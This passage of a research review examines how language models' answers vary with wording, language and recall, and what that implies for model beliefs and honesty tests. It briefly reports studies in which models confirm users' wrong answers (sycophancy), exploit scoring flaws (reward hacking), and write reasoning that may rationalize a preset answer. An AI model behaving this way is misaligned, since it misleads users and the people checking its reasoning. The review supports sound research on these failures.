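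This is strong evidence against taking the largest early gaps at face value. It is weaker evidence against flips, because the average score can stay steady while individual answers flip. In a human check by Hua and colleagues, annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates, and only 73 per cent of the questions were answered correctly under all of them or incorrectly under all of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52 per cent. Hua and colleagues read these numbers as high agreement, but the template changed the outcome on about a quarter of the questions overall.

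Marking errors could account for some of that quarter. If annotators misjudged 1 per cent of answers at random, about 11 per cent of perfectly stable questions would appear unstable, because each question has 12 answers that could be misjudged (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). Only a higher error rate could explain the whole difference. Rigid scoring cannot explain Faghih and colleagues' factual results, because their models wrote free answers and the graders judged meaning.

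Another design avoids part of the problem by changing only the question. *perturber* (2026) kept the answer options identical and introduced a slip into the question that a real user might make. Edits involving easily confused words left each model's score almost unchanged but altered about fifty answers per model. The models never wrote out their answers. Scoring still used option probabilities, so an altered answer means that the model ranked a different option first.

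### Paraphrases that change the question

The other objection is that the two prompts may not mean the same thing. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same thing only if the club isn't a sports club. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are nearly equivalent when the owner has one dog, but disliking chihuahuas is not the same as disliking dogs.

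*AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored how unusual the result was. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 with the original prompt and 6.57 with one rewording. The different creatures don't contradict each other, since the task has no single right answer. Another rewording added the detail that the creature had "evolved" on its planet. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.07 with that version and 3.07 with the original. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since there were only ten responses per wording.

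The same problem affects one of the largest datasets. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) made ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. Some variants were paraphrases, but others added hedges such as "roughly" or buried the task in unrelated background. A model that gives a looser answer to a looser instruction is behaving sensibly. They found that instructions with higher average scores had less variation between versions (R² = 0.70), but the scale stopped at 100, so an instruction that scored near the top had little room to vary.

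Their remedy shows how much ambiguity contributes. They rewrote vague requests such as "Check the inputs" as precise ones such as "Validate function parameters", so the model no longer had to guess what the user wanted. The spread of scores on programming tasks fell by 40.7 per cent. In Faghih and colleagues' test, by contrast, at most 8 per cent of the pairs failed the human check. Some flips there may reflect a changed question, but the conclusions stayed the same under stricter checks of meaning.

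### Why different words lead to different answers

A model receives a question as a sequence of tokens, so rewording the question changes the sequence. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer in a stack computes new lists, called hidden states. The model computes its next-token distribution from the final hidden state. Two wordings therefore start from different numbers, and they lead to the same answer only if the layers remove the difference or make it too small to change which token is most likely.

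Ordinary training does not require the layers to remove the difference between two wordings of a question. The training objective adds up a penalty for each example, based on the probability the model gave to the right text after that example's prompt. No term compares the answers to two wordings. A model can therefore learn to answer one wording well and another badly, unless what it learns from the first happens to carry over.

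Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical account of how the difference reaches the answer. They treat the model as a function that takes a hidden state h and returns log π(y | h), the logarithm of the probability of a particular next token y. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent at one point, gives

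log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient, ∇log π, measures how steeply the output changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Wording would stop mattering if either the gradient or the distance between the two hidden states were close to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in the later layers, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and their product rose. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison instead moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

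A modest change in log probability is enough to change which answer is most likely when the top answers are close. A fall of 0.3 multiplies an answer's probability by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. An answer at 50 per cent drops to 37 per cent, and another may become more likely, whereas an answer at 95 per cent drops to 70 per cent and is still the most likely.

Liu and Chu's formula sets an upper limit on the change, so the actual change can be small even when the limit is high. The tangent is also accurate only for small differences, so it may be inaccurate at the distances they measured. They tested the causal claim by making the two hidden states match at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. This is to be expected, since it removes part of the difference that the later layers work from. Their models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and mostly old.

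The account does fit one pattern in larger models. Typos moved the hidden states further than paraphrases did, because a misspelling can break a familiar token into several unfamiliar pieces. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell far more when words were damaged than when questions were paraphrased.

### Training a model to ignore wording

If ordinary training never compares two wordings, an obvious remedy is to add that comparison. Sadrieh tested several ways to do this on four models. The simplest mixes many phrasings of each instruction into the training data. A second penalizes the model when its output probabilities differ between phrasings of the same example. A third adds a penalty designed to make the hidden states of matching prompts more similar.

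Each of these improved accuracy, but none reliably reduced the variation on individual examples. The output penalty made the model consistent only on prompts like those in its training data. The penalty on hidden states grouped examples by correct label instead of by prompt meaning.

Sadrieh traces part of the difficulty to conflicts between phrasings. During training, each phrasing produces a gradient that pushes every weight up or down, and for 57 per cent of the weights at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these pushes, so opposing ones partly cancel. If three phrasings push a weight by +3, +2 and −1, the average is about +1.3. Sadrieh's method averages only the pushes in the majority direction, which here gives +2.5.

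When Sadrieh retrained all of a model's weights in this way, the variance on individual examples fell by nearly half, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 29 per cent, so much of the sensitivity remained. On average, 54 per cent of the variability came from the combination of a phrasing with a particular example, rather than from any single phrasing, so a prompt that helped on one question could hurt on another.

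Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training, in which the model first writes its own paraphrases of the question and then answers with all of them in its context. They report that the share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but for some of these the share of wrong answers rose much more. Qwen3 8B went from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent correct and from 48.3 to 76.3 per cent incorrect, because it guessed far more often instead of declining questions it could not answer.

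### What a flip shows about belief

If a model reliably names one city when a question has a comma and another when it doesn't, neither answer reflects a settled view, because the comma has no bearing on which city is right. This conclusion applies to that one claim and not to the whole model, since GPT-4.1 got the same grade for every wording on about 70 per cent of the SimpleQA questions.

Faghih and colleagues interpret the flips more optimistically, arguing that if at least one wording produces the right answer, the model probably has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it consistently. That may often be true, but a model that is only guessing is also more likely to be right at least once if it gets more attempts. With a 10 per cent chance of guessing right on each of five wordings, it has a 41 per cent chance of being right at least once. To distinguish knowledge from guessing, a researcher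 would need to know how often the right answer appears compared with each wrong one.

A model's answer can also flip without any change in its beliefs. A typo might turn the question into one about a different person, and the model could answer both versions from stable beliefs about each person. An experimenter who wants evidence about the model's beliefs therefore has to check how it understood the prompt as well as what it answered.

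The BeHonest benchmark treats giving the same answer across prompt formats as part of honesty, and other researchers have compared how often honest and deceptive answers change when the question is paraphrased. Sensitivity to wording complicates all such tests, including those that compare a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure. A prompt that applies pressure also uses different words, so some answers would change even if the pressure had no effect. Before counting changed answers as lies, a tester has to measure how often the neutral answer changes when only the wording does.

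## Asking questions whose answers must fit together

Some consistency tests ask questions with different meanings, chosen so that the answer to one limits which answers to the other would be consistent. Researchers pair a claim with its negation, a probability with a bet, an answer with a later judgement of that answer, or a fact with the same fact asked in reverse. A model that answers "yes" to every question would pass any paraphrase test, but it would fail a test that asks whether a claim is true and then whether the same claim is false. Researchers can often tell that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

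Some pairs clash only under an extra assumption. Suppose a model says that an event is 60 per cent likely, then refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The expected gain from the bet is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8,

so anyone who wants as many points as possible on average should accept. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is one third here. But a cautious person might refuse the bet without being confused about the odds. No attitude to risk can reconcile "X is larger than Y" with "Y is larger than X".

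### Models that reject their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, the agreement between a model's answers and its later judgements of them.

A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so Li and colleagues designed their tests to prevent this. In arithmetic, they asked the model for a correct answer and a deliberately incorrect one, then tested whether it accepted the first and rejected the second. In trivia, the model had to pick out its own "correct" answer from a pair in random order. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. GPT-4 averaged 75.8 per cent, with 95.3 per cent on trivia but 62.0 per cent on a puzzle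 about changing one number in a sum to reach a new total. Some of these failures are not contradictions about a fact. For example, if a model tries to write a wrong answer, accidentally writes a right one and later accepts it, the test counts that as inconsistent.

Newer models still judge some facts better than they produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 about the scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. They calculate that if two people disagreed about a score and each asked the model to confirm their version, it would confirm only the right version in 70 per cent of disputes, both versions in 10 per cent and neither in 17.6 per cent. This calculation multiplies the separate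 rates (0.80 × 0.12 ≈ 0.10 for both), which assumes that the two replies are independent, so the real rate of contradiction could be higher or lower.

Davidson and colleagues studied how these gaps arise by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When further training replaced the answer with a new one, the models produced the new answer but often still confirmed the old one. The training text did not include statements that the old answer was wrong, so it did not train the models to reject it.

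A gap between what a model writes and what it accepts isn't always a contradiction. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model may almost never write "oganesson" but still rightly accept it, because there are seven correct answers and people mention helium far more often. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. Their corrected score for an answer y is

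log P(y | asked for a right answer) − log P(y | asked for a wrong answer).

Suppose a model writes "helium" with probability 0.40 when asked for a right answer and 0.004 when asked for a wrong one. For "oganesson", the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.00002. Dividing the first probability by the second gives both words a score of 100, although the model is 200 times as likely to write "helium" under either request. This correction assumes that a word's general popularity affects its probability equally under both requests.

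A model's approval of its own answer is weaker evidence of truth than it seems. Suppose a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and its later check are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right in 84 per cent of the cases where they agree, since 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84. If the check repeats the original errors, the two always agree and are still right only 70 per cent of the time.

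Models tend to repeat their errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that were easy for any model to accept. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own mathematics than in other models'. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so they may simply have been subtle.

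### Giving the same answer both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They removed pairs where the same answer to both could make sense, and asked each remaining question ten times. They were looking for systematic contradictions, so a pair counted only if it met three conditions:

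- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On that type of comparison, the model favoured "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The less accurate question was one where this bias pointed to the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini met the conditions on 13.5 per cent of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on two pairs, or 0.04 per cent. These models are now old. The conditions exclude most, but not all, contradictions due to random sampling. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected more answers from the eight most consistent models, an average of 76 per cent of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

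The models' written reasoning sometimes changed to suit the answer. In 198 of 200 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one run, its reasoning correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, and its reasoning in one of them was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. In other pairs of questions, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates.

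Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the model often settles on an answer first and then builds reasoning to justify it. As evidence, they report that a model's internal representations partly encode the bias before the reasoning begins. They also find it plausible that changing the question changes which facts the model recalls, and they have not settled which explanation is correct. They write that the pattern "suggests deliberate rationalization", but a habit of answering "no" to a certain type of question could produce it without any aim to mislead. Both explanations therefore allow for an innocent source, although a user who trusted the written reasoning would be misled about where the answer came from.

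### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

We can't tell from one pair of conflicting responses whether a model has no view or has a view that it expresses badly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore asked for 16 responses about each case and tested whether a single degree of belief could account for them all.

The experiments used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a profile of a patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

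For each case, the model gave a numerical probability, two multiple-choice estimates of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came in three forms:

- act if the probability is at least a stated threshold
- act given that missing a real case costs r times as much as a false alarm
- accept a bet that wins r points or loses 1

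The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model that maximised its expected score would make the same decision in all three forms.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the 16 responses are related only through z. If P is the probability that the model says yes to a particular decision, then

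log[P/(1 − P)] = α + β · log[z/(1 − z)].

Each decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. A larger β makes the decision depend more sharply on belief. Together, α and β determine the tipping point, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely. Without restrictions like these, one number could in principle encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would mean little.

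The formula separates two reasons why a model might refuse the bet in the opening example. Suppose z is 0.6 and the tipping point is one third, as the bet requires. With β = 4 the model accepts 99 per cent of the time, but with β = 0.5 it accepts only 63 per cent of the time, because its decisions are noisy. If β is 4 but the tipping point is 0.7, the model accepts only about 15 per cent of the time. Its refusals are then predictable, and they result from applying the wrong threshold to a stable degree of belief.

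After fitting the formula on some cases, Smolin and Wilder turned to new cases, where they inferred z from the three likelihood estimates and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions to predict the estimates. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Chance would give 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much less. For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula on two of the three domains, or two of the three forms of decision, and tested it on the remaining one. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

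Concordance measures only the order of the cases, so a model can score well while using the wrong thresholds. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder do not call the difference irrational, because it could reflect risk aversion.

They also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning per case, then sampled five probability estimates after each passage. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the passages. To compare an estimate with a bet fairly, a tester should therefore ask for both after the same passage.

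These results support describing the most capable models as having beliefs in these tasks, in the working sense of a state that predicts answers across contexts. Some philosophers would require little more than this for belief, while others would accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. Each task also involved only a single decision about a yes-or-no question, with the evidence supplied in the prompt, so the results are little evidence of whether a model has a settled view on something like an obscure person's birthday. Predictable answers may also be inaccurate or insincere. A model would be just as predictable if it overestimated every patient's risk, or if it reported a false probability and consistently acted on it.

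### Training models to agree with themselves

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose adding the comparison between answers that ordinary training lacks. They define a function φ that compares a group of related answers and equals 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. One version of their proposal trains the model to maximise

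L + λ · E[φ],

where L is the ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average consistency score and λ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that this is practical because recognising a contradiction is easier than writing consistent answers from scratch. A model could avoid contradictions by never committing itself to anything, so they recommend keeping the ordinary objective as well.

In an early version of the idea, Li and colleagues collected a model's answers and its judgements of them, kept only the pairs that agreed, and trained the model on those. After three rounds, the average consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model, rose from 65.1 to 94.1 per cent. Its answers also improved on average, without any human-written solutions, because answers that the model judged correct were more likely to be right.

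Training can make answers agree without making them true, and the same experiment contains examples. On trivia, consistency rose from 79.9 to 96.4 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 66.3 to 67.5 per cent. On the number puzzle, consistency stayed at about 97 per cent between the second and third rounds while accuracy fell from 62.5 to 47.5 per cent.

Such training can also strengthen bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models particular faults, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). But they usually increased sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42 per cent of runs reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure for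 consistency removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. Their follow-up tests complicate this account, because training on the model's own answers without selecting for agreement accounted for much of the improvement.

Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty, and that a model could become consistent by following an unsafe policy coherently. They argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as the range of linked questions grows. This argument is less convincing if developers train and test the model on the same kinds of question, because the model will have learned to make those answers match.

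## Facts that are stored but not always recalled

A language model can answer a factual question wrongly because the fact is missing from its weights, or because the fact is stored there but the model doesn't recall it in response to that question. A model that never learned the fact can only guess, while one that recalls it for some questions but not others may state it in one conversation and contradict it in the next.

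Accuracy scores can't distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but failed to recall. Faghih and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model answered any one wording of the question correctly, which could also happen through a lucky guess. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, based on prompts that resemble the text from which the model probably learned the fact.

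### When a fact counts as encoded or known

Each fact in the study links a subject, which comes first in a Wikipedia article, to an object, which comes later. A direct question asks for the object and a reverse question asks for the subject. Calderon and colleagues grade each question q by

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of right responses and i the number of wrong ones. Vague responses and refusals count as neither. The model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5.

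A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two training-like prompts. One gives the article up to just before the object and has the model continue. The other gives the same text but ends with a direct question. A fact counts as known if the model passes all four ordinary questions, which come without the article text. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question phrased close to the article and one phrased more conversationally.

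For example, according to Wikipedia, three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Suppose a user pastes in the opening of the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, stopping just before Paterson's name, and the model continues with "Bobby Paterson" in seven of eight responses. The grade is 0.875, so the fact is encoded. In a new conversation, another user asks who the bassist was. The model names Paterson in two of eight responses and Neil Cunningham, a wrong option from the study's multiple-choice version, in the other six. The grade is 0.25, so the fact is not known. If these rates hold, there is about a 66 per cent chance (0.875 × 0.75) that the first user gets the right name and the second gets the wrong one.

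### How much models store, and how much they recall

The study's benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two training-like prompts, the four ordinary questions and a multiple-choice version of each ordinary question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and the researchers used web search to remove any with more than one right answer. Thirteen models responded to every question eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without thinking. Calderon and colleagues used only the responses without thinking to measure encoding, so that a model could not work out the answer from other facts.

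The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for five of the models. At most 1 per cent of facts fall outside these groups, because the model recalled them with thinking but failed both encoding prompts.

| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
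| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without thinking, though, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall about 26 per cent of all the facts, and GPT-5 about 34 per cent. Most of the strongest models' errors on this benchmark therefore concern facts they had stored.

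Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the obscure facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points.

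The definitions account for some of these gaps, because a model needs to pass only one of two prompts to encode a fact but all four questions to know it. A model that has a 90 per cent chance of passing each prompt, with or without the article text, would encode 99 per cent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66 per cent (0.9⁴) if its failures were independent. The definitions can distort the popularity gap in the same way. With pass rates of 95 per cent for popular facts and 85 per cent for obscure ones, the encoding gap would be 2 points and the knowledge gap 29. Real failures tend to cluster on the same facts, which makes the distortion smaller, but a fair estimate of how much the article text helps would apply the same rule to prompts with and without it.

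The contradictions remain despite this objection. When a model fails a question, at least half of its gradable responses are wrong, yet if it has encoded the fact, it usually answers another prompt correctly. Some of the failures come from reverse questions, which were harder for most of the models. But GPT-5 also failed at least one of the two direct questions for about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded.

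Phrasing seems to have mattered less. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between success rates on the formal and conversational wordings. But Faghih and colleagues' results showed that an overall rate can stay steady while performance on individual questions changes.

Figures from Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall improves with size in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The 4-billion-weight version recalled about 24 per cent of its encoded facts without thinking, and the 27-billion-weight version recalled about 47 per cent. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger adds to what it stores without necessarily improving recall. Recall failures did make up a larger share of the larger model's errors, but mainly because it had far fewer facts missing.

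### Why thinking helps with simple facts

The WikiProfile questions don't need step-by-step reasoning, but thinking still improved the answers. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20 per cent of the facts that were not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. It does not rule out deduction, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

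In the models trained to think, thinking also increased the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that thinking makes the answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by luck. The Gemma 3 models were not trained to think, only instructed to reason step by step. For three of them, the instruction made at least one right answer more likely but consistently right answers less common.

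Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated the mechanism by switching thinking on and off in the same models. Their first explanation is extra computation. A model does a limited amount of processing before each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more processing in total. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the sentence once helped less. On the first set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

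In one case, the model gave the wrong year for the chemist Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. When it thought first, it gave the right year, 2018, even though its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search. It also gave the right year after meaningless filler of similar length.

The second mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. These facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked better than filler of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first gave a wrong name. With the earlier kings listed in its context, it correctly answered Birendra, but with filler it named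 the seventh king. In the bassist example, thinking about the other members of Love and Money could help in the same way, by recreating part of the article's opening.

A model that supplies its own reminders may make some of them up. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 of its own passages of thinking per question. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts in a passage were correct, and 26.4 per cent of the time when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

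Hard questions could explain part of this difference, since they may produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared passages about the same question and still found fewer right answers after a false fact. Lines fitted to this comparison had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Some of the rates came from as few as ten passages, and random error in them can lower the slope, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A false fact may also be a symptom of poor recall in that run and not affect the answer itself.

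Thinking can therefore reduce or increase inconsistency. It makes many stored facts easier to recall, but if one run begins with a true reminder and another with an invented one, their answers may contradict each other.

### Answers that change with the language

Translating a question removes nearly all its overlap with the text where the fact appeared. For *ECLeKTic* (2025), Goldman, Shaham and colleagues wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. One question was who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, a fact familiar to German speakers but rarely mentioned elsewhere. When Gemini 2.0 Pro got a fact right in the original language, it also got it right in translation 65 per cent of the time. Newer models show the same problem.

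Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Asked in Hindi when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992. Its answers in Hebrew were often wrong, but they were scattered around the right year. If the model could not reach the Hindi fact from Hebrew at all, those answers should have been guesses spread over centuries.

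Piratla and colleagues describe this pattern with the temperature formula. The model gives the possible answers the same relative scores in both languages, but in the second language it multiplies them all by a smaller number, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 in Hindi, the top answer has a probability of about 0.67. Halving the scores for Hebrew lowers it to 0.51. A Hindi answer and a Hebrew answer would then differ about 57 per cent of the time, although the same answer is the most likely in both languages.

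The researchers tested this account by drawing ten answers per question in each language, converting the answers' meanings into numerical representations, and comparing the averages across languages. On about 90 per cent of the ECLeKTic questions, the averages were as close as those of correct answers in different languages. This supports the view that the model has a single shared store of facts but uses it less confidently in some languages. Similar averages are weaker evidence than identical answers, though, because different but related names can have similar representations.

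Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, report a result that fits less easily with this account. On a test of general facts in 13 languages, a model thinking in the question's language was right 62.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 61.2 per cent with a majority vote over 13 attempts. If the problem were only scatter, the vote should have helped. When the model instead considered where the fact came from and chose a language to work in, a vote over 13 attempts was right 75.0 per cent of the time. Changing the language seems to help the model recall facts that it misses even after repeated attempts in the same language.

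More accurate answers automatically agree more often, so Diskind and colleagues calculated how much consistency the gain in accuracy would produce by itself. Combining answers reached through all the languages made the model's answers 6 points more consistent than the gain in accuracy alone would have made them.

The writing system appears to be a larger obstacle than the language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found that five open models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question used the same script as the fact's original language. After they allowed for script and for each model's reading ability, sharing a language made no significant further difference. Giving three models the original spelling of names raised accuracy by only 2.1 points on questions that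 crossed scripts, so difficulty recognising names in another script explains just a small part of the gap.

A model may also answer differently in different languages because of what it reads. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two documents in different languages, with facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. When the documents conflicted, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. Both versions were in the model's context, so its answers changed because it relied on a different document, not because it failed to recall a fact.

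### Whether a stored fact is a belief

A model that completes an article correctly has usually stored the information, but it may not believe it. A model can complete "Sherlock Holmes lived at" with "221B Baker Street" without believing that Holmes existed. Completion shows that the model can reproduce the contents of a certain kind of text, which may include fiction, errors and opinions as well as facts.

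In the working sense, a belief is a state that predicts answers across many contexts. A fact that a model produces only when given the opening of its article does not meet that standard, while one it gets right on all four ordinary questions comes much closer. Facts that the model recalls only after thinking are harder to classify. Calderon and colleagues compare them to a name on the tip of someone's tongue, and we would normally say that such a person still believes the fact. But people can usually tell when they haven't recalled a name, whereas the models in the study often gave a different one.

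Giving the wrong name is not necessarily dishonest either. A claim is an honesty bug only if it goes against the model's judgement at the time, and a fact the model didn't recall when asked may have played no part in that judgement. Evidence from the model's internal activations could help settle whether the fact played a part.

Failures of recall can also cause errors in tests for lying. Ren and colleagues establish a model's belief by asking a neutral question three times, but a model that can't recall a stored fact may give the same wrong answer each time. If the scenario that applies pressure includes details from the original article, the model may recall the right answer. The test would record a lie, although the answer under pressure was true and only the model's recall had changed.

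## The reversal curse: knowing that A is B but not that B is A

Most of the models that Calderon and colleagues tested recalled facts less well when a question reversed the order of the source text. The reversal curse is an extreme form of this difficulty, in which a model that learned "A is B" in training cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their best-known example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

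"The Reversal Curse" reports a test of how common this failure is. Researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. Because a parent may have several children, they asked ten times and counted a success if at least one answer was the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded for 33 per cent of the pairs. It had supplied all the pairs itself, so for about two thirds of them it could name the parent when given the child but failed in ten attempts to name the child when given the parent.

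Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training text. They suspect the text rarely mentions a celebrity's parent before the celebrity. To test the idea properly, they needed facts whose wording they controlled.

### The experiment with invented people

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and paired them at random. The training sentences always put the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different phrasings. A third group of people appeared in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that such sentences are reversible. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on all the sentences and tested it with new wordings.

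When the question followed the training order, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the exact name 96.7 per cent of the time and the exact description 50.0 per cent. Descriptions are longer, so they are harder to match exactly. When the question reversed the order, the model gave the right name 0.0 per cent of the time and the right description 0.1 per cent. Picking one of 30 names at random would have been right about 3 per cent of the time.

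A model can assign the right answer a higher probability without ever producing it, so the researchers also compared the probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes. In one run of the largest model, the average log probability was −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for the random ones, so the right names were, if anything, slightly less likely. Larger training sets, other training settings and a model from a different family did not help either.

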